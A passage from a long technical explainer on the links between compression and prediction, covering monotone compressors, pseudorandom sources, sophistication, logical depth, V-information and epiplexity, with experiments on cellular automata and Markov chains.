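The opposite conversion, from predictor to compressor, is fast. To encode a string, arithmetic coding needs the point where the string's interval starts, which is the total probability of all strings that come earlier in alphabetical order. There may be an enormous number of these, but the coder can group them by the position where they first differ from the string. For each position, it multiplies the probability of the string's preceding symbols by the combined probability of the symbols that rank before the string's next one, then adds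 up the results. In the weather example, with sun ranked before rain, only "sun, sun, sun" comes before "sun, sun, rain", so the interval for "sun, sun, rain" starts at 0.32, the probability of "sun, sun, sun". Encoding a million symbols takes a million forecasts, as many as the predictor makes when it reads them.

### gzip as a generator

To predict the byte that follows a text x, Delétang and colleagues compress x followed by each of the 256 possible bytes. If ℓ is the compressed length in bits, byte b gets the weight 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb)), so a byte that adds little to the compressed length gets a high weight. Dividing each weight by the sum of all 256 gives the probabilities. Repeatedly sampling a byte from these probabilities and appending it to x turns any compressor into a generator.

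"Language Modeling Is Compression" tested gzip as a predictor on photographs 500 pixels wide and 290 high, with Chinchilla for comparison. Each received the left half of a row and generated the other 250 pixels, with every row treated separately. Neither produced a coherent picture. Chinchilla's continuations looked plausible at first and got worse as the row went on, while gzip's were much noisier throughout.

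Part of the difference is that gzip compresses much worse than Chinchilla (not counting the model's size), so even a perfect conversion would yield a weak predictor. The shortcut weakens it further because it tries only one byte at a time, while gzip saves space on repeated phrases. The first byte of a phrase may save nothing by itself, so the forecast can miss a continuation that gzip would store in very few bits.

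The shortcut also uses the wrong quantity, because ℓ(x) is the code length of x as a complete text, while the probability that a text begins with x depends on all the complete texts that begin with x. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between any two weights must be a power of two.

Mazor and colleagues show the effect with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and an arithmetic coder that knows this probability. Heads adds 0.74 bits of surprise and tails adds 1.32. The code for a single head is two bits long and the code for a single tail is three, so the weights are 2 to 1 and the method gives heads a probability of 2/3. After one head, the forecast is 2/3 again. After two heads, the codes for the two possible continuations are equally long, so the forecast is 1/2.

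Over a long run, the method forecasts 2/3 a little more than half the time and 1/2 otherwise, but never 0.6. Its average excess loss is about 0.02 bits per toss, or about 20,000 bits over a million tosses. The arithmetic coder itself wastes at most two bits on the whole million because it rounds only once, at the end of the string, whereas the predictor built from it rounds at every toss.

### Compressors that keep alphabetical order

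In a preprint dated 9 October 2026, Mazor and colleagues prove that monotone compressors can be converted into predictors efficiently and without this build-up of error. A compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, if whenever one string comes before another alphabetically, its codeword does too.

Arithmetic coding preserves alphabetical order because it lays out the strings' intervals in that order. Many good codes don't preserve it. If the letters a, b and c have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the shortest prefix code gives them the codewords 10, 0 and 11, which put the letters in the order b, a, c when sorted. The best order-preserving prefix code uses the codewords 0, 10 and 11, and averages 1.75 bits per letter instead of 1.5.

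By the theorem, arithmetic coding turns an efficient predictor within δ bits of the entropy into an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits. Conversely, an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the entropy yields an efficient predictor that is also within δ bits. These figures are averages for complete strings, so the two-bit gap does not grow with the length of the data.

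The earlier code for pairs of tosses illustrates the second direction. It assigns 0 to two heads, 10 to heads then tails, 110 to tails then heads, and 111 to two tails. This code preserves order if heads ranks before tails.

1. **Decode random bits.** Toss a fair coin as many times as there are bits in the longest codeword, and decode whichever codeword the result begins with. Three random bits begin with 0 half the time, so this procedure outputs two heads with probability 1/2. In general, it outputs a string x with probability at least 2^(−ℓ(x)), so the surprise of x is at most the length of its codeword. (If the random bits begin with no codeword, the procedure outputs the last string whose codeword sorts before them.)
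2. **Locate prefixes by binary search.** Read the random bits as a number, here from 0 to 7. Because the code preserves order, a larger number never gives an earlier string. The numbers 0 to 3 give two heads, 4 and 5 give heads then tails, 6 gives tails then heads, and 7 gives two tails. The numbers whose output begins with a particular prefix therefore form one unbroken run. A binary search finds each end of the run by repeatedly halving the range. For the prefix "heads", the run goes from 0 to 5.
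3. **Take ratios.** The probability of a prefix is the length of its run divided by the number of possible values, so the forecast for heads on the first toss is 6/8. The run for two heads has four numbers, so after one head the forecast for another is 4/6.

Forecasts of 3/4 and 2/3 are poor for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, but they are no worse than the code they come from, because their average log loss of 1.29 bits per pair of flips equals the code's average length.

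Binary search makes the conversion efficient because it finds one of 2^ℓ numbers in only about ℓ steps. The result is still far from practical, because each step has to decode a string. If the only decoder is another binary search, one forecast for a million-bit file could take around a trillion runs of the compressor.

Mazor and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains why language models make good compressors while predictors built from compressors do badly. That is probably only part of the explanation for gzip, which would make a weak predictor under any conversion. The theorem also doesn't rule out a better method of converting gzip. The leading programs in the compression contests don't need converting, because they already consist of a predictor joined to an arithmetic coder.

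### A perfect code that no efficient predictor can match

If one-way functions exist, turning an efficient compressor into an efficient predictor requires some condition on the compressor. Suppose a source picks a random 128-bit seed, stretches it to 256 bits with a pseudorandom generator, and writes the 256 bits followed by the seed. The source writes 384 bits but has only 128 bits of entropy. A compressor can keep only the seed, since the decompressor can recreate the other 256 bits by running the generator. The compressor and decompressor are both fast, and no code is shorter on average.

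A left-to-right predictor processes the generator's output before the seed. An efficient predictor can't distinguish those 256 output bits from coin tosses, so it uses about 256 bits to encode them, twice the entropy of the whole string. With unlimited time, it could then compute the seed from the output, but an efficient predictor may need up to 128 more bits to encode the seed.

Mazor and colleagues prove that with n-bit seeds, for any fixed ε > 0, every efficient predictor wastes at least (1 − ε)n bits on average once n is large enough. The proof uses the previous section's test, which checks whether a predictor saves more bits than it likely could by chance on random strings. A predictor that wasted only 0.9n bits would average at most 1.9n bits on the generator's 2n-bit outputs, so it would save at least six bits on roughly 5% of them, but on at most 1.6% of random strings.

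This compressor still generates new data well when it decodes random bits, because each random seed decodes to a perfect sample from the source. But the binary search fails, since the codewords are seeds and their order is unrelated to the alphabetical order of the strings they generate. The seeds whose output begins with a particular 100 bits are scattered over the whole range, and the predictor would have to count them to forecast the 101st bit.

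Next-bit pseudoentropy, a quantity from cryptography, measures how random a source looks to an efficient observer who reads it one bit at a time. For the source above it is at least about 2n bits, even though the strings compress to n bits. Haitner, Mazor and Silbak showed in 2023 that if no efficient code compresses a source to k bits, its next-bit pseudoentropy is at least k − 2. The example shows that the converse, that high next-bit pseudoentropy rules out efficient compression, fails for codes in general. The new theorem implies that it holds for order-preserving codes, to within two bits.

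The compressor does not need to preserve order if even "infinitely-often" one-way functions do not exist. These are a weaker kind of one-way function, which must be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but may be easy to invert at the others. Without them, any efficient compressor for an efficient source of bits gives an efficient predictor. Decoding random bits gives an efficient source close to the real one, and Impagliazzo and Luby's method from the previous section can then predict it, as it can any efficient source.

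This conversion adds a small statistical error. The predictor's distribution over whole strings is within ε of one that wastes no more bits than the compressor, meaning that their probabilities for any event differ by at most ε. This ε can be one over any polynomial in n, such as 1/n¹⁰. The guarantee is weaker than a bound on log loss, because a predictor can satisfy it and still have an enormous loss on a few rare strings.

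Other researchers have had little time to check the preprint, but its proofs are short and combine familiar tools: arithmetic coding, binary search, pseudorandom generators and the 1989 result of Impagliazzo and Luby.

### The same data in another order

The 384-bit strings become easy to predict if the source writes the seed first. A predictor gives each of the 128 seed bits a probability of one half, then runs the generator and predicts the other 256 bits with certainty. Its total log loss is 128 bits, equal to the entropy. The compressor that keeps only the seed now also preserves order, because the strings sort by their first 128 bits.

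The order of the data makes no difference to a predictor with unlimited time. The entropy of a pair is the entropy of the first item plus the entropy of the second given the first, and this total is the same whichever item comes first. Kolmogorov complexity has the same property, up to a small term. For an efficient predictor, the total can depend on the order. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two primes and their product, where a predictor that sees the primes first only has to multiply them, but one that sees the product first has to factor it.

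They prove a general result for any one-way permutation f, a one-way function that reshuffles the n-bit strings. If x is a uniformly random n-bit string, then y = f(x) is too, and whichever comes first takes n bits to predict. Predicting y after x takes almost no bits, because f is easy to compute, but predicting x after y takes more than c log₂ n bits for every constant c, once n is large enough.

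The proof turns the predictor into an attack on f. Given y, the attacker guesses x by drawing one sample from the predictor's forecast. The guess is right with a probability equal to the average probability that the predictor gives to the true x. Because f is one-way, this probability is below 1/nᶜ for every c, so the predictor's average surprise is at least c log₂ n.

The guaranteed gap is much smaller than the nearly n bits in the previous example, because the definition of a one-way function requires only that the chance of inverting it be negligible. A stronger assumption guarantees a larger gap. For example, if no efficient attack on f succeeds more than once in 2⁸⁰ tries, encoding x after y takes at least 80 bits.

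Finzi and colleagues also show that an efficient model that can read such pairs in either order must violate Bayes' theorem if it predicts well in the easy direction. The theorem requires the probability of x times that of y given x to equal the probability of y times that of x given y. For at least one pair, the model's values for these two products differ by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

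To see the effect in trained networks, they used the cellular automaton rule 30 on a ring of n cells. They ran the rule for eight steps from a starting row and trained Transformers on the starting and final rows in both orders. The networks' loss reached the entropy when the starting row came first, but stayed above it as n increased when the final row came first.

They chose rule 30 because it is a conjectured one-way function, but eight steps of it are not hard to undo. Under rule 30, a cell's new value is its left neighbour's old value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. The new row and two adjacent cells of the old row therefore determine the next old cell to the left, and repeating this recovers the rest of the ring. The first two cells have only four possible pairs of values, and a wrong guess usually leads to a contradiction when the calculation returns to its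 starting point. Undoing eight steps means following at most 4⁸ = 65,536 chains of guesses, so the time grows in proportion to n.

The experiment is therefore evidence about what these networks learned, not proof that the backward direction defeats every efficient predictor. Still, the two directions require very different amounts of work before the first forecast. Going forward, each cell of the final row depends on only 17 cells of the starting row, whereas a predictor going backward may have to search around the entire ring before it can forecast any cell with confidence.

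Order also affects predictions of ordinary data. Finzi and colleagues cite two studies in which models predicted English text better from left to right than in reverse, and their own networks predicted chess games less accurately when the final position came before the moves. Reordering Wikipedia's articles helps fx2-cmix compress them, but it would not help a predictor with unlimited time and memory, because it could only add the bits needed to restore the original order.

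## Measures of structure for an observer with limited computation

Log loss measures what a predictor fails to predict. Measuring how much a good predictor has to learn requires a measure of the structure in the data. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity don't work for this, because both are highest for random noise. A million fair coin tosses have an entropy of a million bits, the maximum for a million binary symbols. Their Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly about a million bits too, since few strings have short programs. Yet a predictor has nothing to learn from the tosses and can do no better than give each outcome a probability of one half. Both measures are close to zero for a million zeros and somewhere in between for a million bits of encyclopedia text, although a predictor has far more to learn from the text than from the zeros or the tosses.

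A measure of structure should therefore be low for the zeros, low for the tosses and high for the encyclopedia.

### Sophistication

Moshe Koppel proposed a measure called sophistication in 1988. It splits the shortest description of a string into a model and the remaining data, and counts only the model. Suppose a program p prints the string x when it receives the input d. Together, p and d describe x in |p| + |d| bits. Among all such pairs whose total length is within c bits of K(x), the sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p:

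soph(x) = min |p|, where p(d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c.

The program p must also halt on every input. Without this condition, p could always be an interpreter for a programming language, with the shortest program for x as its input. An interpreter has a fixed length, so every string would get the same low score. The condition excludes interpreters because they run forever on some programs.

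For the coin tosses, p can print its input d, which is the sequence of tosses. For the zeros, p prints as many zeros as d specifies. Both programs are very short, so both strings have low sophistication, as they should.

Mathematicians have proved that highly sophisticated strings exist, but they can't prove that any particular string is one. Finzi and colleagues trace this to a theorem that Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that no proof in the system shows that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. The reason resembles the argument that no program can compute K(x). A program could search through all proofs for the first one that some string's complexity exceeds L, and then print that string. For large enough L, this program would be shorter than L bits, which contradicts the proof it found. A string's sophistication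 can't exceed its complexity by more than a constant, so no proof can show that a particular string's sophistication is much above L either. On typical machines L is at most a few thousand bits, whereas large AI models store terabytes.

Sophistication also ignores running time. Two mixing fluids form intricate swirls, but the swirls have low sophistication because a short program with enough time could simulate them from random starting data. According to Finzi and colleagues, the best program for a truly sophisticated string has a running time that grows faster than any computable function of the string's sophistication.

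The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) counts only programs that finish within t steps. Finzi and colleagues show that trying to repair sophistication by replacing K(x) with Kᵗ(x) makes the measure useless. The program p can now be an interpreter with a timer, which stops after t steps and prints 0 if its input hasn't finished. It halts on every input, and d can be the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Every string then has the same constant sophistication.

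### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth, also published in 1988, measures time instead of length. The depth of a string at significance level s is the shortest running time of any program that prints the string and can't be compressed by s bits or more. The second condition excludes programs that are fast only because they store an answer that a shorter program could compute.

Coin tosses are shallow, because a program that contains them is incompressible and prints them quickly. A million zeros are shallow too. A program can produce a string that is probably deep by starting with 256 zeros, applying a cryptographic hash function a trillion times, each time to the previous result, and using the final 256 bits as the seed of a pseudorandom generator that prints a million bits. A faster program could store the seed and skip the hashing, but it could be compressed by perhaps 200 bits,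 since a few instructions can compute the seed. At a significance level of 100 bits, the faster program is too compressible to count, so the string's depth is about the time taken by a trillion hashes, if no shortcut exists. At 300 bits, the faster program counts and the string is shallow.

Bennett's slow-growth law states that a short, fast program can't turn a shallow string into a deep one. The argument has three steps:

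1. Suppose a program p prints x in T steps and can't be compressed by s bits. Suppose another program q turns x into y in t steps.
2. Running p and then q prints y in about T + t steps.
3. Any description of this combined program also describes p, which has no description s bits shorter than itself. So the combined program can't be compressed by more than about s + |q| bits.

The depth of y, at a significance level of about s + |q|, is therefore at most about T + t, so y can be deep only if it was computed over a long time or from something already deep.

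The hashing example also shows why depth doesn't measure what an observer can learn. The string took a trillion steps to make, but to anyone who doesn't know how it was made, it looks like a million coin tosses. Later researchers connected depth with sophistication through the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any computable function, so even an enormous running time corresponds to only a little sophistication.

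### Usable information

Sophistication and depth are properties of a string, whoever reads it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead start with a set of predictors V that the observer is allowed to use, such as all networks of a certain size. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves on Y without other information, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it achieves when it also sees X. The predictive V-information is the difference:

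I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V must let a predictor ignore X, so V-information can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with fixed Gaussian errors, V-information is proportional to the variance of Y times R². A linear probe of a network's activations therefore measures a kind of V-information.

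For example, let X be two fair coin tosses and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X carries one bit of Shannon information about Y, because X determines Y. But logistic regression, which applies a smooth threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs, can't use this information. Neither toss alone helps predict Y, and no weighted sum of the two gives a lower average loss than guessing, so the V-information is zero. If we replace the second toss with a bit that records whether the two tosses differed, logistic regression can predict Y with a loss as close to zero as we like, and the V-information rises to one bit.

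Computation can therefore increase V-information, whereas no processing of X can increase its Shannon information about Y. These facts are compatible because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message determines the plaintext, but a program that analyses language can predict almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it.

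V-information also depends on direction. If h is a one-way function and V contains the efficient predictors, X gives a lot of usable information about h(X), but h(X) gives much less about X. As long as V isn't too flexible, V-information can be estimated from samples with an error bound that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. Shannon information is much harder to estimate when the data have many dimensions. With batches of N examples, estimates from one popular method can't exceed log N, even when the true value is higher.

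V-information has two weaknesses as a measure of structure. It measures how much X helps to predict Y, not how much a predictor has to know. If X is a million coin tosses and Y is a copy of X, the V-information is a million bits, but the predictor only has to copy. Finzi and colleagues also object that V limits the time a predictor takes to run, but not the time needed to find it. If all the messages in a collection are encrypted with the same secret key, V may include a small program with the key built in. The V-information is then high, although no training procedure could find that program.

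### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues return to the two-part code and limit the running time of the model. A model here is a program that can draw samples from a distribution over strings and calculate the probability of any given string, both within T steps. For a random source X, let P* be the model that minimises

length of the program + average log loss on X.

The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, and the average log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy. X is usually a whole dataset, so the log loss grows with the amount of data, while the program's length is counted only once. More data therefore justify a longer program, so epiplexity usually grows with the size of the dataset.

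For a thousand tosses of the biased coin, the two-part code with 16 possible biases used 4 bits for the bias and 469.3 for the tosses. Leaving out the fixed program that does the decoding, the epiplexity of this source is a few bits and its time-bounded entropy is about 469. For fair tosses, the model is a short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant. The epiplexity is also a small constant for a source that alternates 0 and 1 forever.

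A model must be able to calculate a string's probability efficiently. A pseudorandom generator doesn't qualify, even though it can produce its strings quickly, because it can't efficiently calculate their probabilities without the seed.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a generator's n-bit output has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Let ε be the largest advantage that an efficient test has in telling the output from coin tosses. For efficient models,

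time-bounded entropy > n − 2 − nε, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and nε is negligible if the generator is secure. The proof of the first inequality uses the same kind of test as before, which checks whether a model saves more bits than it could on random strings. The second follows by subtraction. The model that treats every string as equally likely has a total code length of n + c, so the best model's program and log loss can't add up to more than that. The log loss already takes nearly n bits, which leaves almost nothing for the program.

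### How much epiplexity is guaranteed

Pseudorandom data have almost no epiplexity, so it is not obvious that any source has much. Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources do if one-way functions exist, but their theorem guarantees only that epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, an efficient function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Each sample is m random bits, x, followed by the function's output on x, about 4m bits long. A model with the key built in needs about 2m bits, m for the key and m for x, while a model without it would need about 5m because the output looks random.

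The next step is to rule out short models. If a single program predicted well for more than a negligible fraction of keys, it could be used to distinguish the function from a truly random one. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) programs of s bits or fewer, so together they predict well for at most 2^(s+1) times a negligible fraction of the keys. If s is log m, this is still less than all the keys, so there is at least one key for which none of these programs predicts well, and the best model for that key must be longer than log m bits.

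The guarantee is only logarithmic, for the same reason that the guaranteed gap between the two orders of a one-way permutation is logarithmic. If we again assume that no efficient attack succeeds more than once in 2⁸⁰ tries, the guarantee rises to nearly 80 bits, which is still tiny compared with the structure people expect in text.

The structure in this example is also odd because it is a secret key that no efficient learner could find from the data. The formal definition limits the model's length and running time but not the computation used to find the model. Finzi and colleagues' objection to V-information therefore applies to their own definition too, though not to their experiments, where they count the computation used to train the networks.

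### Estimating epiplexity by training networks

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks. They train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and choose the one with the shortest two-part code within a computation budget that covers both training and prediction. The hard part is measuring how many bits describe the trained network, for which they use two methods.

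The first estimate is the total loss during training minus the trained network's loss on the same data, a subtraction that Blier and Ollivier used with prequential codes. On a graph of loss against amount of training data, this is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, if a network averages 3.1 bits per token over a million training tokens and ends at 3.0, the estimate is 100,000 bits.

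This method needs only an ordinary training run, but it is not rigorous. Each of the two losses is an upper bound on the complexity it estimates, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give an upper bound. The argument also relies on a property of Kolmogorov complexity that fails when programs have a time limit, so it doesn't guarantee a description that a computer could decode within the budget. Yang and colleagues proved a theorem for deterministic training that supports the subtraction under certain conditions, but it covers only the length of the description, not the time needed to decode it.

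Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the second method, which produces an actual code for a trained network. A student network learns from examples that it generates itself, and a stronger teacher network selects which ones it trains on. The sender has both networks and the receiver has only the student. The code works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver use the same random seed to draw the same numbered list of examples from the student.
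2. The sender goes down the list, accepting each example with a probability proportional to the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's, and transmits the number of the first one accepted.
3. The receiver looks up that number, and both train their copies of the student on the example.

Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9. The ratios are 1.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, so the sender accepts every head and one tail in nine. The accepted tosses are heads 90% of the time, just like the teacher's. For long batches, transmitting the number of the accepted example takes about log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits per toss. More efficient selection rules reduce this to nearly the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is 0.531 bits. Once the student also gives heads 0.9, the sender accepts the first example every time and the messages take almost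 no bits. A prequential code would still use 0.469 bits per toss, because it has to reproduce one particular sequence.

The length of the student's description is therefore roughly the total KL divergence between teacher and student over training, plus a few bits per message, and the receiver never needs the teacher. Qiu and colleagues report descriptions of about one bit per parameter for language models whose size and training data suit the computing budget. They also found that among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions.

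Sending a network this way would usually be impractical, because the number of candidates the sender must examine grows exponentially with the KL divergence. A batch with a divergence of 100 bits would need about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Researchers can still calculate the code length by drawing examples directly from the teacher, which Finzi and colleagues say is two to ten times slower than the first method.

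The subtraction method usually gives estimates several times larger, though both methods tend to rank datasets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues explain that subtraction gives roughly what the second method would with a single, fully trained teacher throughout. A teacher that improves alongside the student stays closer to it, so the messages are shorter. They warn that the two methods may not always agree. Both methods also consider only the networks the researchers trained, so a shorter program of some other kind could exist for the same data.

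### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used the second method to compare web text, records of online chess games and small greyscale images. They trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on up to five billion tokens, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A token was one character in the text and chess data and one pixel in the images. (A figure caption in the paper gives one billion tokens, but the main text and the appendix both give five billion.)

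Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was time-bounded entropy, mostly from the unpredictable values of individual pixels. Epiplexity was a small fraction of the total for all three.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. One part of the loss shrinks as (D₀/D)^β, where D is the number of training tokens and D₀ and β are constants fitted to each kind of data. With the subtraction method and unlimited computation, the epiplexity of a dataset of N tokens comes to

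β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × N^(1−β).

For a trillion tokens, the listed constants give about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) for language and about 5 billion bits for the pixels of 32-by-32 images. These are roughly 3% of the total information in the language data and 0.2% of that in the images.

These figures depend on how the data are encoded. Finzi and colleagues' estimates for images rose when each token stood for a patch of the image instead of a single pixel. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) therefore treats epiplexity as a property of data in a particular representation. The formula also gives higher values to data that networks learn slowly. Slow learning may mean that the data contain a lot of structure, or that the network is poorly suited to them, for example when it reads an image as one long row of pixels.

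Finzi and colleagues also looked at whether data with more epiplexity produce better models. Earlier researchers had trained 1.3-billion-parameter language models on 125 billion tokens, using a method that favours the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. These models did better on later tests than models trained on an ordinary mixture, and the selected data had higher estimated epiplexity. The higher epiplexity was partly to be expected, because the subtraction method also gives high scores when the loss keeps falling. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task.

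### Five sources compared

The table compares the measures on strings of n binary symbols, except for English text. The cellular automaton is rule 54 after many steps, and the observer already knows the starting row. V-information here means how much the earlier data help predict the later data. A question mark marks an entry based on experiments or conjecture, and the pseudorandom column rests on the assumption that pseudorandom generators exist.

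| Measure | All zeros | Coin tosses | Pseudorandom, 128-bit seed | Rule 54 | English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | n | At most 128 bits | 0 | About 1 bit per letter (?) |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Near 0 | About n | At most 128 bits plus the generator | Near 0 | At most 0.71 bits per byte of enwik9 |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Low | Low | Unknown |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Low | High (?) | Unknown |
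| V-information, efficient predictors | 0 | 0 | Near 0 | Partial (?) | Almost 3 bits per letter (?) |
| Time-bounded entropy | Near 0 | n | Almost n | Medium (?) | Most of the total (?) |
| Epiplexity | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | High (?) | High (?) |

The V-information for English comes from Shannon's experiments. Predicting from letter frequencies alone takes about 4.1 bits per letter, while people who had seen a hundred letters of context needed at most 1.3 bits.

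The last two entries for rule 54 come from networks that Finzi and colleagues trained to predict the automaton's later rows. These entries apply only to an observer without enough time to run the rule step by step. An observer with enough time would need only the eight-entry table and a short program to apply it, so the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy would both be close to zero.

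## When predicting takes more knowledge than generating

Premise 4 is that the regularities in data are the ones by which the source works. Two earlier cases weakened it. Machines with different mechanisms can produce identical records, and Kepler's laws predict the planets' motion without using gravity. The cellular automaton rule 54 adds a third difficulty. An eight-entry table generates its data, yet networks that predict those data seem to learn far more than the eight entries. If so, a predictor with limited computation may need knowledge that its source doesn't contain.

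### A murder mystery and a hash

In a 2019 talk about the language model GPT-2, which Finzi and colleagues quote, Sutskever described a murder mystery that eventually names the murderer. If a model can predict the name, he argued, it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. Finzi and colleagues point out that the author need not have made the same inference. An author can choose the murderer first and then invent clues to fit.

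Suppose an author picks one of six suspects at random and writes five clues. Each clue fits the culprit and has a 50% chance of fitting each innocent suspect. A reader who ignores the clues gives the right name a probability of 1/6, which is 2.58 bits of surprise. A reader who crosses off everyone the clues rule out averages about 0.15 bits, because 85% of the time only the culprit is left. Predicting the name well therefore requires deducing it from the clues, which the author didn't have to do to write the story.

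That skill saves only about 2.4 bits per book, while a novel of half a million characters takes roughly half a million bits to encode. Simpler habits, such as noticing that the first person the police arrest is rarely guilty, might also provide part of the saving, so one correct name is weak evidence of detective work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued more broadly in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet isn't limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Another gives a hash and then the input that produced it. Anyone can write such lists by choosing the primes or the input first, but a predictor sees the product or the hash first, so it has to factor the product or reverse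 the hash to predict what follows.

The task is this difficult, but its difficulty is a poor guide to what a real predictor will learn. If the input is long and random, no efficient predictor can reverse a good hash, so its loss on the input is the full entropy and training can't reduce it. But if the input is one of 50,000 English words, a predictor that sees the hash can hash all 50,000, find the match and save nearly 15.6 bits. Limited predictors can learn something new only in cases like this one, where inference takes more work than generation but is still feasible.

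### Why inference is harder than sampling

Both arguments involve a source that picks a hidden cause z and then turns it into data x. As with the pseudorandom generator, sampling takes one choice of z and one run of the process, while giving a probability to x means adding up every cause it might have come from:

P(x) = Σ P(z) × P(x | z),

where the sum runs over every possible z.

A predictor with unlimited time can try every possible cause, which takes almost no extra knowledge because the instructions for doing it have a fixed length. With limited time, it needs a shortcut, which takes bits to describe. Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best efficient predictor can be than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor has more time than the generator.

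The problem affects any model trained by maximising the probability of the data, not only predictors that read from left to right. For example, a variational autoencoder has one network that turns hidden causes into data and another, the encoder, that infers the causes from the data. The encoder is needed to estimate probabilities during training, but someone who only wants new samples can discard it afterwards.

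### Rule 30 with some cells missing

To test this, Finzi and colleagues started with a random row of 32 cells and ran rule 30 for four steps. A Transformer received the starting row without its first h cells and had to predict the final row. They varied h from 0 to 5.

An ideal predictor can fill the gap in all 2ʰ ways, run the rule on each version, and predict each cell of the final row from the fraction of candidates that give each value. With two cells missing, there are four candidates. If three of them have a 1 in the first cell of the final row, the predictor gives a 1 there probability 3/4. After seeing the true value, it discards the candidates that got it wrong. The probability it gives each true value is the fraction of remaining candidates that match it, so over the whole row the probabilities multiply to 1/4, and the total surprise is two bits. In general it is h bits, because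 here each way of filling the gap leads to a different final row.

The networks' loss settled at h bits for each h. The computation they needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were checking every candidate. Their estimated epiplexity, the length of the model in the shortest two-part code within a computing budget, also increased with the number of missing cells. The source only runs the rule forward and deletes some bits, while the predictor has to run the rule and track which starting rows are still possible.

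The exponential growth might not continue far beyond the experiment's five missing cells. After four steps, each cell of the final row depends on nine cells of the starting row, and neighbouring cells share eight of those nine. A predictor that reads from left to right therefore never needs to track more than 2⁸ = 256 combinations at once, however long the gap. But this method is cleverer than checking every candidate, and the generator contains neither.

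### Markov chains with missing rows

Checking every candidate is a general method of last resort. In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues used a source for which a much better method exists: a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had eight symbols, so a table with eight rows of probabilities specifies it. For every example they drew a new random table and generated 512 symbols from it. The network received the table with h rows missing, followed by the sequence.

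The source looks up the row for the current symbol and draws the next symbol at random from that row's probabilities. A predictor that has the row can use the same probabilities. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from the sequence so far. For example, if A followed four of the first ten Cs, Laplace's rule for eight symbols gives A a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8) ≈ 0.28 after the next C.

When between one and seven rows were missing, the networks' loss eventually reached the theoretical value for a predictor that looks up the available rows and estimates the others by counting transitions. Early in training, the loss matched that of a predictor that also looks up the available rows but uses only the overall frequency of each symbol for the others. The estimated epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when all or none of the rows were missing, where a single strategy is enough.

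This is the clearest case of a network learning a method that is absent from the generator. Finzi and colleagues inferred the method from the loss without examining the network's internal state, but the loss is strong evidence here because matching its theoretical value requires something equivalent to counting. The network could not have memorised the missing rows, since the tables were new and random each time.

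### Three automata over 48 steps

In those two experiments, part of the source's state was hidden. A predictor may need a description different from the source's even when it can see the entire state. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rules 15, 30 and 54 on rows of 64 cells. They ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row to get past the untypical early behaviour, then used the resulting row as the starting point. Networks with one to nine layers had to predict the row 48 steps later.

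- **Rule 15** inverts and shifts the row at every step. After 48 steps the inversions cancel, so the final row is the starting row shifted by 48 places. The loss fell quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- **Rule 30** gave the networks nothing they could use. The loss never fell, so the time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was close to zero.
- **Rule 54** produced a loss that fell slowly and kept falling as the researchers spent more computation. The time-bounded entropy was intermediate and the epiplexity was high.

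The three programs are almost identical and run for the same number of steps, so the amount of learnable structure in their output doesn't depend only on program length or the amount of computation.

However, these estimates are not epiplexity as formally defined, because the definition allows any efficient program. Running one of the rules for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 table lookups. Finzi and colleagues wanted to encode 100 million final cells, which takes about 4.8 billion lookups, and a laptop can do that in less than a minute. By their formula for computing cost, training a network with 10,000 parameters on a single batch takes about 12 billion operations. With that much computation allowed, the shortest two-part code for any of the three rules is a small program that runs the rule, and both the true epiplexity and the true time-bounded entropy are close to zero.

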